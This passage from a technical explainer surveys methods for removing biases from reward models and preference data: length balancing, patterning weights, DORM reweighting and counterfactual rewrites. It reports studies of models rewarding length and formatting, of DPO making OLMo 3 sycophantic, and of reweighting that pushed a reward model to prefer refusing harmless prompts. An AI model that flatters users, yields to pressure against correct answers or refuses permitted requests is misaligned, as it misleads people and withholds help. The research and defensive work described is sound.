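In the second row, 100 pairs carry half of the total weight, and a labeling mistake in one of them counts nine times as much as a mistake elsewhere. Open datasets are much closer to the first row. In the three that Singhal and colleagues studied, the longer answer won 56% to 63% of the time, so these weights would leave an effective sample at least 93% as large as the original dataset. Balancing several cues together shrinks the effective sample further. If three unrelated cues each went with the winner 90% of the time, balancing all three would reduce 1,000 pairs to an effective sample of about 47.

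Even when longer and shorter responses win equally often after weighting, winners can still be longer on average. If the longer winners exceed their losing responses by an average of 60 words and the shorter winners fall short by only 30, winners are still 15 words longer overall. Singhal and colleagues therefore balanced the whole distribution of length differences. They grouped pairs by the size of the difference, in bins of 10 tokens, and discarded pairs until the longer response won as often as the shorter one in each bin.

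A developer can also balance the pairs only partially. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains small reward models to choose data for DPO and sets the degree of balancing with a temperature $\tau$. If the preferred response is the longer one in a share $f$ of the pairs, the method samples such pairs at the rate $\sigma\big((2f-1)/\tau\big)$. A high temperature brings the rate close to one half. At $\tau = 1$, a 60–40 split becomes 55–45 and a 90–10 split becomes 69–31. Below about 0.5, the formula makes a mild imbalance worse. The paper's ablation removes the balanced sampling together with a length term in the loss, so it doesn't show what the sampling contributes by itself.

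### Why balancing can overshoot

Partial balancing makes sense because some of the imbalance may be legitimate. Suppose that in the 1,000 pairs the longer answer is really the better one two-thirds of the time, and that raters ignore length and pick the better answer 80% of the time. The longer answer then wins 600 times, exactly as in the first row of the table, although nobody favors length. The weights of 0.83 and 1.25 change these labels as follows:

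| | Longer answer is better | Shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 667 | 333 |
| Better answer wins, original labels | 80% | 80% |
| Better answer wins, after balancing | 73% | 86% |

The balanced data resemble comparisons from a rater who dislikes length. The weights multiply the odds that the longer answer wins by 0.83/1.25, or two-thirds, at every level of quality. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the weighted data will therefore subtract 0.41, the log of 1.5, from the longer answer's margin, or 2.2 if the split is 90–10. Full balancing is about right only when longer answers are no better on average, so that the raters' preference for length accounts for the whole imbalance.

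In the two-feature example from the first section, balancing gave length a weight of −0.20, which makes the correlation between margin and length exactly zero. Balancing therefore also removes reward for quality that correlates with length, just as subtracting the average score for each length does.

Singhal and colleagues got close to that zero on two of their three datasets. They also tried training on only the roughly half of pairs where an earlier reward model had small margins, in case a few easy pairs were causing the bias.

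| Dataset | Length–reward correlation: standard / balanced / low-margin half | Accuracy: standard / balanced / low-margin half |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.72 / −0.13 / 0.67 | 61.5% / 52.6% / 58.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.55 / −0.09 / 0.31 | 70% / 61.9% / 59.5% |
| RLCD | 0.67 / 0.62 / 0.57 | 80% / 73.1% / 77.2% |

Accuracy fell everywhere, but part of the drop may not reflect worse judgment of quality. If the held-out labels favor longer answers as much as the training labels do, a reward model loses accuracy on them when it stops using length. On WebGPT, though, the balanced model was barely more accurate than guessing, which suggests that most of the original model's advantage over guessing came from length.

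Balancing hardly reduced the correlation for RLCD, which is puzzling. Singhal and colleagues suspect that reward models rely on easy features even when the data is balanced, but dropping the easy pairs didn't help much either. RLCD's preferred answers, which come from a model prompted to be helpful, may also share some property, such as specificity, that correlates with length in the new answers used to measure the correlation. Balancing word counts would not reduce the weight the reward model gives that property.

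### Patterning: from a benchmark target to one weight per pair

Developers can balance only the cues they can name and count. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied a different method, *patterning*, to reward models. It starts from a desired change in benchmark results and works backwards to a weight for each training pair.

They first trained an ordinary reward model from Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 pairs from the Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2 dataset, after excluding 2,504 pairs in which truncation had made the two answers identical.

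Next they computed the average Bradley-Terry loss on each of RM-Bench's three splits, where the richer style belongs to the correct answer (Easy), to neither (Normal) or to the wrong one (Hard). Their main target for the changes in these losses was $d\mu = (2, -1, -2)$, which means a higher loss on Easy and a lower loss on the other two. They wanted the model to do worse on Easy because a style bias inflates accuracy there.

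The third step estimates how each training pair affects each split. Retraining the model 74,508 times, leaving out one pair each time, would be far too expensive. Wang and colleagues instead sampled many slightly different versions of the trained model, by continuing training with added noise and a pull back towards the original parameters. Some versions happen to fit a given pair better than others do. If those versions also have a lower loss on Hard, then giving the pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. The estimate, called a *susceptibility*, is

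$$\chi_{ij} = -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\phi_i,\; \ell_j - L\big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is the loss on split $i$, $\ell_j$ is the loss on pair $j$, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance runs over the sampled versions. A positive value means that more weight on the pair raises the loss on that split.

The fourth step solves for the weights. If $s_j$ is the change in the weight of pair $j$, the predicted change in the losses is proportional to $\chi s$. With three splits and 74,508 pairs there are three equations and 74,508 unknowns, so many solutions exist. The pseudo-inverse selects the one with the smallest sum of squared changes:

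$$s = \chi^\top(\chi\chi^\top)^{-1}\,d\mu, \qquad \rho_j = 1 + \alpha s_j,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. A small example with two splits and four pairs shows how this works. The target is to raise the Easy loss by 1 and lower the Hard loss by 1.

| Pair | Effect on Easy loss | Effect on Hard loss | Weight at $\alpha = 1$ | Weight at $\alpha = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a long, formatted answer won | −1 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
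| B: a plain answer beat a formatted one | +1 | −1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| C: a correct answer beat a wrong one in the same style | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| D: the label is wrong | +1 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

Pair C is the most useful and pair D is harmful, but patterning changes neither pair's weight, because each pair moves the two splits in the same direction. Patterning is a method for shifting a bias, and it won't necessarily find bad labels.

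The last step is to train a new reward model with these weights. A negative weight, such as −0.5 for pair A, would train the model to make the loss on that pair as large as possible. Wang and colleagues instead swap the two answers and use a weight of 0.5. This is only a heuristic, because the swap's gradient is $e^{m}$ times that of the negative weight, where $m$ is the original margin, or 7.4 times for a pair with a margin of 2. Swapping also reverses judgements that may have been correct. With the three-split target, 5.3% of the pairs, nearly 4,000, were swapped. The weights had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.56, which gives an effective sample size of roughly three-quarters of the dataset.

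### Results on Gemma 2 9B

Wang and colleagues also tried a finer target with fifteen losses, one for each split in each of five categories: chat, code, math, prompts to refuse and prompts to answer. These are the average accuracies over five training runs:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
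| Three-split target | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The three-split target cut the gap between Easy and Hard from 45 points to 17. Accuracy on Normal hardly changed, so the model became less biased towards the richer style but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The effect varied widely by category. In chat, Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% and Easy fell from 90.5% to 65.5%, which closed the gap. In code, accuracy changed by no more than one point on any split.

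Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard shows that the weights did what they were designed to do, but it isn't independent evidence that the model is less biased. RewardBench 2 is a better check, and accuracy there fell under both targets. They had also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing the target and strength, so the real losses may be slightly larger. A gentler setting, with a target of (4, −1, −2) and a lower $\alpha$, raised the Hard score by 9.2 points and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by only 0.2 points. They did not train a policy, so their results don't show whether any of these reward models is harder to exploit.

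The formula is also a first-order approximation, valid for small changes in the weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their changes are far too large for it to be reliable. They treat the pseudo-inverse as giving a useful direction for the change and tune the strength by experiment.

### Is patterning more than length balancing?

Patterning should at least outperform simple length weights, which need no susceptibilities. In the three-split version, a pair's weight tends to fall as the preferred answer gets longer in words relative to the rejected one, but the correlation is only −0.23. Weights also tend to fall when the preferred answer has more bullet points and headings, but these correlations nearly disappear among the 17,029 pairs whose answers differ by fewer than 30 words. This version therefore did little about formatting specifically, although formatting is one of the two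 things that vary across RM-Bench's styles.

Wang and colleagues compared patterning to weighting by length alone. In a single run, the length-only weights raised Hard accuracy to 72.0% and lowered Easy accuracy to 46.3%, so the model now had a strong bias towards the plainer answer. RewardBench 2 accuracy fell by 9.4 points, compared with 1.5 points for patterning in a matching run.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because the length-only weights were extreme. In a linear fit, patterning's weights fell by 0.13 for each standard deviation by which the preferred answer was longer than the rejected one. The length-only weights fell by 2.5, about 19 times as steeply. A pair whose preferred answer was one standard deviation longer got a weight of −1.5, and one whose preferred answer was one standard deviation shorter got 3.4. The weight turned negative, which swapped the label, once the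 preferred answer was more than about 0.4 standard deviations longer. Only pairs that differed in length by more than one standard deviation kept a weight of 1. Wang and colleagues note that they didn't tune this baseline and that a gentler slope might do better. They also didn't test ordinary length balancing, so a well-chosen length weight might achieve much of the same gain.

Patterning takes much more compute than SteerRM, which Sun and colleagues built to suppress formatting features inside a finished reward model. Estimating the susceptibilities for patterning took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 GPUs, and each new target then needs a full training run. SteerRM needs no training and gained up to 13.2 points on Hard, close to patterning's 14.2, though on a different reward model.

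Reusing the weights spreads the cost. Wang and colleagues trained three other models with the weights from Gemma 2 9B and the three-split target:

| Model trained with the Gemma 2 9B weights | Hard, before / after | Easy, before / after | RewardBench 2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% / 57.6% | 85.8% / 68.1% | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% / 57.9% | 87.7% / 71.7% | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% / 49.4% | 86.2% / 84.2% | −0.6 |

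The weights worked about as well on the other Gemma models as on the original. On Llama, the gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6, so it may be close to zero. The training pairs were the same in every case, so the right weights depend on the model as well as the data. A developer could plausibly compute weights on a small model and use them on a larger one in the same family, but shouldn't expect them to work across families.

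### How the weights taught a reward model to prefer refusals

The three-split target had one serious side effect, on RM-Bench prompts that sound alarming but are harmless, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these prompts, the correct answer helps and the incorrect one refuses. On the Easy comparisons, where the helpful answer has the richer style, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, which is close to chance. Accuracy also fell on Normal, from 92.2% to 75.4%, but rose on Hard, from 74.9% to 89.1%.

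Because patterning attaches a weight to each pair, Wang and colleagues could look for the cause in the data. They used a text search to find refusals and compared the average weights:

| Training pairs | Number | Average weight |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74,508 | 0.97 |
| Only the preferred answer refuses | 2,384 | 0.96 |
| Only the rejected answer refuses | 3,466 | 0.51 |
| – and the preferred answer is over twice as long | 2,112 | 0.27 |
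| – and the preferred answer is no longer than the refusal | 767 | 1.07 |
| Neither side's refusal involved: rejected answer doesn't refuse, preferred answer over twice as long | 10,153 | 0.56 |

The 2,112 pairs with short rejected refusals lost most of their influence, and 27% had negative weights. After the label swap, that 27% trained the model to prefer refusing. Length explains about 60% of the drop in the 2,112 pairs' average weight, since the average for other pairs with a much longer preferred answer fell to 0.56. The rest of the drop is specific to refusals. Of the 2,112 pairs, 1,956 came from WildGuard, a safety dataset, and all but one of those had a harmless prompt with a suspicious framing. They were the training examples most like the prompts on which the reward model now failed.

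To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues set the weights of the 2,112 pairs back to 1, left the other weights alone and retrained. Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts recovered to 83.0%, so the fall shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3. The fall on Normal shrank from 16.8 points to 4.5. Overall Hard accuracy rose slightly to 57.0%, and RewardBench 2 accuracy stayed at 76.0%.

This failure is an example of the overshoot described above. A helpful answer is nearly always longer than a one-line refusal, so length and quality go together on these prompts, but a target that averages over all prompts still penalizes the long answer. The fifteen-loss target sets a separate goal for each category, so Easy accuracy on the harmless prompts fell by only 1.7 points. But it swapped the labels of 18.1% of all pairs, about 13,500, and lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2. Restoring 2,112 weights by hand gave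 a larger gain on Hard and a smaller loss on RewardBench 2, but fixed less of the refusal problem.

### One weight per dataset

Other reweighting methods aim at accuracy in general. *DORM* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) learns example weights that minimize the reward model's loss on a small validation set with high-quality labels. It starts from a prior weight of $\exp(u - \gamma q)$, where $u$ measures how much the model's predictions vary when parts of the network are randomly switched off, and $q$ measures how far the average prediction is from the label. Uncertain examples therefore start with more weight, and examples whose labels are far from the average prediction start with less. An inner optimization then trains the reward model with the current weights, while an outer one adjusts the weights to reduce validation loss, with a penalty for moving far from the prior.

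In an ablation, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 85.3% to 90.2%, and on its Chat Hard category from 72.8% to 84.8%. Training time rose modestly, from 2.4 to 3.5 hours per epoch. The model predicts ratings on twelve attributes instead of fitting Bradley-Terry comparisons, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with those for patterning.

To save computation, DORM gives every example in a dataset the same weight. Three of its five sources are also in the Skywork mixture, including WildGuard and OffsetBias. WildGuard's weight stayed near 0.24 throughout. Within WildGuard, Patterning's three-split weights averaged 0.96 for pairs that reject a harmful request and 0.43 for pairs that answer a harmless one. Giving both groups the same weight would have prevented the refusal failure, but it also rules out any correction that requires weighting them differently.

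OffsetBias is a more informative case because its developers built it to counteract the biases of automated judges. DORM cut the dataset's weight from 0.16 to 0.06. Patterning's fifteen-loss version gave it more weight than average, since its pairs tend to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard. Zhang and colleagues take DORM's result as a sign that OffsetBias is noisy or less reliable. The low weight could also mean that the validation labels favor the same cues as the training labels, in which case pairs that oppose those cues would raise the validation loss. A developer who learns weights from a validation set therefore needs to check first whether its labels favor the cue.

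### When no single pair shows the cue

All of these methods assume that some pairs contribute more to the bias than others. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe a case where that assumption seems to fail. They measured how often OLMo 3, a language model with public training data, switches from a correct multiple-choice answer to a wrong one after the user objects with a remark such as "Are you sure?" They counted each switch as sycophantic agreement and averaged the rate over 1,000 questions and 11 objections.

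The 7-billion-parameter model gave in 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterwards. Yet the roughly 260,000 preference pairs contain no clear example of the behaviour. Only 4% are multi-turn conversations, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. An AI judge found agreement with the user's view in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. A developer who measured agreement in this dataset would therefore find no bias towards it that reweighting could correct.

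The difference seems to come from which models wrote the answers. In nearly half of the pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one. On the same test, the larger model gives in 13.6% of the time and the smaller one 0.6%. A model trained on these pairs alone gave in more than a third of the time. Reversing their labels cut the rate to 0.6%, but accuracy on the full set of questions also fell from 56% to 39%.

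The mathematics of preference training suggests a reason. If model $C$ writes every preferred answer and model $R$ every rejected one, the score that best predicts the labels is

$$r(x,y) = \log \frac{p_C(y \mid x)}{p_R(y \mid x)},$$

plus a constant for each prompt. It measures how much more likely $C$ is than $R$ to write the answer. A policy trained towards this score moves towards $C$ and away from $R$ in general, including in situations that the training prompts never cover. Across 15 pairs of writers, the log of the ratio between their sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate.

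The more sycophantic writer was usually also the larger and more capable one, so sycophancy may not be the only difference that matters. The OLMo 2 models are an exception, since the 7B model gives in more often (46%) than the 32B model (27%). Preferring the 7B model's answers led to a rate of 17.9%, compared with 11.9% when the 32B model's answers were preferred, which supports Blank and colleagues' explanation. But something other than the writers' sycophancy must have contributed in the case of Llama 3.2, because preferring the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's raised the rate to 21.9% even though the two models are almost equally sycophantic.

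DPO made the model give in more often only when the user's objection was vague. When the objection named a particular wrong option, the model gave in about 97% of the time both before and after DPO.

Removing individual pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers matched the average change in the model's internal activity from before to after DPO, then discarded the 60,000 best matches. The method's developers had used it to remove 63% of another unwanted behaviour by discarding 30,000 pairs. A second method, which selects pairs that resemble the effect of an instruction to yield to pressure, did little better. Training on its top 25,000 pairs gave a sycophancy rate less than three points above that for 25,000 random ones. Filtering is so difficult because even a random sample of the pairs can produce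 the behaviour. In random samples of the Qwen pairs, 10,000 gave a rate of 14%, 50,000 gave 27%, and 75,000 were enough to match the full dataset.

If every pair pushes the model slightly in the same direction, weights that average 1 leave the total push unchanged. Patterning would have the same problem, because its susceptibilities measure how a pair differs from the average pair. For a bias that all pairs share equally, the susceptibilities would be close to zero, and the pseudo-inverse would produce large weights mostly from noise. No one has yet tried patterning on a bias of this kind.

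Coarser weights could work better here, because the sources of the pairs do differ. In the other large part of the OLMo 3 data, GPT-4.1 selected the pairs from the answers of 23 models, and training on that part alone gave a sycophancy rate of 21%. Tülu 3, an older model whose pairs all came from a similar selection process, fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept its prompts but had the two Qwen models write the answers, the rate rose to 27%. They recommend using models with similar levels of sycophancy to write the answers, for instance by drawing both answers from a large pool.

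The experiments cover DPO and six related training objectives, none of which uses a separate reward model. The formula for the best score also applies to a Bradley-Terry reward model, so one trained on the Qwen pairs could learn to recognize the larger model's writing. The experiments don't test whether it would then reward giving in to the user. If one model writes both answers in a pair, the label can't depend on which model wrote which answer.

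## Writing new comparisons that change one cue and hold quality fixed

Reweighting can only change how much a dataset's existing comparisons count. If the better answer is rarely the shorter one, or if the same model wrote every preferred answer, the developer has to add the missing comparisons, usually by having a language model write counterfactual pairs.

### From a named cue to a training pair

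A developer starts with a cue that a controlled test has shown to affect the score wrongly. To find the pairs it affects most, the developer can use a measure from *DynaCF* (2026), which neutralizes surface properties of the preferred answer, such as formatting or tone, and records how much the margin changes and whether the ranking reverses.

The next step is to write an instruction for the rewriting model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied length by telling GPT-4o to make a response longer but change nothing else. Rewriting models often change other things anyway, so each rewrite needs two checks. Code can usually confirm that the cue changed, by counting words or searching for bullet points. A person, or a model other than the one that wrote the text, must check that the quality stayed the same.

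*Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) gives an example of the second check. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes an answer meant to reverse the original verdict, and DeepSeek-R1 then compares the two answers in both orders. If the pair fails or the two verdicts disagree, the method retries up to a fixed number of times before dropping the item.

How the developer made the pair determines its label, so nobody has to compare the answers to label it. Some developers also discard pairs that existing models already judge correctly. Developers then add the remaining pairs to ordinary preference data, because a few thousand rewrites that change one cue cover only a small part of what a reward model has to judge.

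### Three kinds of pair

Take the prompt "Does water boil at a lower temperature on a high mountain?" and four possible answers:

- **Short, correct:** "Yes. Air pressure is lower there, so water boils below 100 °C."
- **Long, correct:** "Yes, it does. On a high mountain the air pressure is lower than it is at sea level, and because the pressure is lower, water boils at a temperature that is below 100 °C."
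- **Short, wrong:** "No. Water boils at 100 °C at any air pressure."
- **Long, wrong:** "No, it does not. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level, and it also boils at 100 °C on a high mountain, because the boiling point is the same at any air pressure."

The long versions add words but almost no information. A developer can combine these answers into three kinds of pair:

| Kind of pair | Answers | Label | Lesson for the reward model |
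|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Short correct, long correct | Equally good | The extra words are worth nothing |
| Matched pair | Short correct, short wrong | Correct answer preferred | Correctness decides when length can't |
| Opposed pair | Short correct, long wrong | Correct answer preferred | Correctness outweighs length |

A tie acts directly on the cue's weight, but it needs a separate loss because the Bradley-Terry loss requires one response to be labeled the winner. The responses in a matched pair don't differ in the cue, so the pair only raises the weight on quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) makes such pairs by raising or lowering one quality attribute at a time. An opposed pair raises the weight on quality and lowers the weight on the cue. It can also push the cue's weight below zero. If the cue is length, for example, a reward model that favors short answers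 also ranks the pair correctly.

The two-feature example from the first section shows how much this matters. Start from the data whose raters like length at equal quality, and let new pairs make up a quarter of the training set. Each new pair differs by one unit in whatever it varies, and its label is always right. The linearized equations then give these weights:

| New pairs | Cue weight | Core weight |
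|---|---|---|
| None | +0.24 | 0.53 |
| Ties | +0.18 | 0.55 |
| Matched pairs | +0.12 | 0.92 |
| Opposed pairs | −0.18 | 0.95 |
| Half opposed pairs, half with the cue on the better answer | +0.09 | 0.93 |

Matched pairs lower the cue weight indirectly, by raising the weight on quality. Longer answers in the original data are better on average, so the higher quality weight accounts for part of the preference for them. Opposed pairs bring the cue weight to zero when they make up 12% of the data, and above that share the reward model penalizes length. The right share depends on the size of the original bias, so a developer who adds the same number of pairs for every cue will overcorrect for some cues. Putting the cue on the better answer in half of the pairs nearly removes this risk. In this example, the cue weight never falls below −0.03, however many of these pairs the developer adds.

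### Matched pairs for length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, made matched pairs from a collection of 699,000 preference pairs. They sorted the answers into five length bins, with boundaries at 41, 98, 204 and 377 tokens. They kept pairs whose preferred answer was longer than the rejected one and in a different bin, dropped those with the most extreme length differences, and sampled 50,000 of the 225,000 that remained.

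GPT-4o-mini then rewrote the answers in two ways. Content-fixed rewrites change the length but should keep the meaning, for example by adding or deleting filler, repeating a point or turning prose into bullets. Length-fixed rewrites stay in the same length bin but change the content, for example by dropping details or replacing a fact. The two kinds of rewrite together gave about 945,000 comparisons.

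To build the training pairs, Kim and colleagues discarded the original labels and scored the answers with OpenLLaMA-3B as a reference reward model. Suppose it scores the longer answer A above the shorter answer B. GPT-4o-mini then shortens A to A′, which is about as long as B. If the reference model scores B above A′, they infer that A had won because of its length, and they add a training pair in which B beats A′. They also tested rewrites of B. They counted a pair as length-biased if more than half of the rewrites reversed the ranking, which happened for 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47%). For these pairs, they also added comparisons in which an original answer beats a rewrite that keeps its length, A″. The final set had 412,286 pairs.

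Their labels are the weak point. The pairs were sampled so that the dataset's own label always favored the longer answer, A. If A′ has the same content as A, then B should beat A′ only where A had worse content and won because it was longer. A reversal shows that the *reference model* relied on length, but it doesn't show which content is better. A reference model that scored answers only by length would have no good basis for choosing between A′ and B, yet its choice becomes the label.

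Some of the length-fixed pairs have a similar problem. The method assumes that A″ is worse than A, but one of its rewriting strategies is elaboration. In an example about a singer's albums, the elaborated rewrite names two hit songs that the original doesn't mention. If the rewrite is accurate, the label trains the reward model to prefer the less informative answer.

The filter could not catch these errors. It was a classifier that Kim and colleagues trained on the same 945,000 rewrites to recognize whether a rewrite had kept the meaning. They labeled every content-fixed rewrite "equivalent" and every length-fixed rewrite "different". A classifier trained this way learns which instruction produced a rewrite, so it can't detect when an instruction regularly fails. The filter removed less than 1% of the pairs.

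They tested the reward models on both versions of RewardBench and on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people preferred an answer at least two length bins shorter than the other.

| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | Accuracy when the shorter answer is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.6% | 25.0% | 24.9% |
| Original, fully fine-tuned on the new pairs | 50.6% | 27.6% | 49.3% |
| Original, fine-tuned with small added matrices (LoRA) | 49.7% | 28.8% | 24.9% |
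| Base language model trained on the new pairs | 48.6% | 27.8% | 50.8% |

The last column shows that full fine-tuning removed a strong preference for longer answers. Kim and colleagues add that this did not harm general performance, but the original model's general performance was already poor. Random guessing scores 50% on RewardBench and 25% on RewardBench 2, where each prompt has four answers. The original model scored 71.8% on RewardBench's Chat category and 33.4% on Safety, and the fully fine-tuned version scored 49.1% and 52.9%. Both scores moved towards chance, as would happen if the model lost its length preference and became no better at recognizing good content.

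### Opposed pairs from attractive wrong answers

Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built an earlier set of opposed pairs in *OffsetBias*. They first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers that showed a particular bias, but had trouble getting ones of the right difficulty. They then specified the error and let GPT-4 write in its usual polished style. For 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a specified flaw, such as a false fact or a missing part. For another 3,062, GPT-4 invented a similar but different instruction and answered it. The researchers used this fluent, detailed but off-topic answer as the rejected one, and paired it with an on-topic answer from a weaker model or the original dataset. They discarded pairs that two existing judges both got right, which together with their quality checks removed about 60% of the candidates.

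Further training on new data can make a finished reward model forget what it learned earlier. Park and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on OffsetBias and part of the original data, then merged its parameters with those of FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 85.8% to 89.8%. Most of the gain came from Chat Hard, where accuracy rose from 65.1% to 80.7%, while accuracy on Chat fell from 99.4% to 97.2%. Chat Hard includes adversarial pairs from the LLMBar benchmark, and the off-topic method is adapted from one used to make some of those pairs, so part of the gain may come from training on pairs in a similar format.

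On the bias test from Park and colleagues, correct rankings rose from 7 to 14 out of 17 for length but fell from 11 to 7 out of 12 for familiar knowledge, where the wrong answer repeats a well-known fact or idiom instead of following the instruction. Park and colleagues warn that a collection of counterexamples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction" and recommend using OffsetBias only alongside other preference data.

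### Opposed pairs for five cues

OffsetBias later became part of the Skywork preference data, and reward models trained on that data still had large biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four of these models on length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each cue, GPT-4o answered 100 queries, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the cue, and then rewrote the result to remove it, as in RATE. Three people judged each pair of rewrites.

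The reward models favored the exaggerated version in over 60% of cases overall. The rate was 89.5% for structure, 60.1% for length and 47.5% for jargon. People favored the longer version in 33.7% of cases and the version with more jargon in 20.9%. The correlation between the amount of the cue and the preference, averaged over the five cues, was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The models' preferences differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs, which Bharadwaj and colleagues call miscalibration.

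Structure was an exception, because people favored structured versions about as often as the models did on these queries. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers had structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time.

To correct the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer showed the cue. GPT-4o added the cue to the rejected answer, and the preferred answer stayed as it was. They made 500 to 1,000 such pairs per cue, added some ordinary examples for structure and jargon, and fine-tuned each reward model. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often models and people favored the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. The results for each cue were uneven:

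| Cue | Change in how often models favor the exaggerated version (95% interval) | Change in miscalibration (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |

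The drop in average miscalibration comes almost entirely from vagueness and jargon. The models had not favored structure or sycophancy more than people did, so the new pairs made them favor these cues less than people did, an overcorrection that opposed pairs can cause. For sycophancy this may not be a fault, because people favored the more agreeable version about half the time, and a developer may want a reward model to favor it less often than that.

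Vagueness and jargon are also the cues closest to real defects. GPT-4o writes the vague answers under an instruction to touch on many aspects without enough detail, which makes them worse. For these two cues, the reward models may have learned to recognize poor answers better, as well as to ignore a surface property.

The human labels for length and sycophancy are too noisy to show much improvement, because no reward model can closely match a majority vote that is itself close to chance. Bharadwaj and colleagues measure agreement among the three judges by counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three judges choosing at random between two answers would average 75%. Agreement was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy, compared with 85.7% for vagueness.

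Average scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark, hardly changed after training on a single cue and fell by about 0.9% after joint training on length, jargon and vagueness. Joint training reduced how often the models favored longer versions to 45.2%, still well above the human rate of 33.7%.

These comparisons don't include a model given the same amount of extra training on ordinary pairs. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran that control in *RewardExplainer*. They examined one reward model's behavior and identified six cues, including padding, formal wording and restating the user's details. They then used GPT-4o to add the cues to rejected answers from the Skywork data.

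| Reward model | RewardHackBench: before / ordinary pairs / opposed pairs | JudgeBiasBench: before / ordinary pairs / opposed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 70.2 / 74.8 / 77.8 | 62.6 / 65.1 / 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 70.2 / 76.2 / 78.7 | 69.0 / 70.1 / 74.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 76.9 / 77.6 / 78.0 | 75.8 / 76.4 / 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary pairs produced 60% to 71% of the gain. Opposed pairs added more on JudgeBiasBench for the two older models, but made little difference to the newer Skywork model on either test. Without this control, a developer could credit the rewrites with improvements that any extra preference data would have brought.

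### Agreement depends on the prompt

Flattery can be a property of the answer alone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) treats it this way and tests reward models by adding a flattering phrase to the start of rejected answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' sycophancy rewrites are similar because they mainly make the tone more agreeable. Developers can handle flattering phrases as they would length or bullet points.

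Whether an answer endorses the user's belief depends on the prompt as well as the answer. "Water boils at 100 °C at any altitude" agrees with a user who believes it and contradicts one who doesn't. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore define agreement as a function $A(x,y)$ of prompt and answer. They point out that raters can favor whichever side the user takes, so a dataset with equal numbers of users on each side of a debate can still train a reward model to reward agreement. To change only agreement, the developer has to keep the answers fixed and rewrite the user's opinion in the prompt.

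It may then seem natural to require that an answer get the same score under both prompts. But the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on margins between answers to the same prompt, so the data leave each prompt a free constant $c(x)$, which can differ between the two prompts for no meaningful reason. Suppose the score is

$$r(x,y) = q(y) + b\,A(x,y) + c(x),$$

where $q$ is quality, $b$ is an unwanted bonus for agreement, and $A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. With $b = 0.75$, the scores for two fixed answers about boiling water might be:

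| User's stated opinion | Score of correct answer | Score of wrong answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the correct answer | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 |
| Agrees with the wrong answer | 4.25 | 3.25 | 1.00 |

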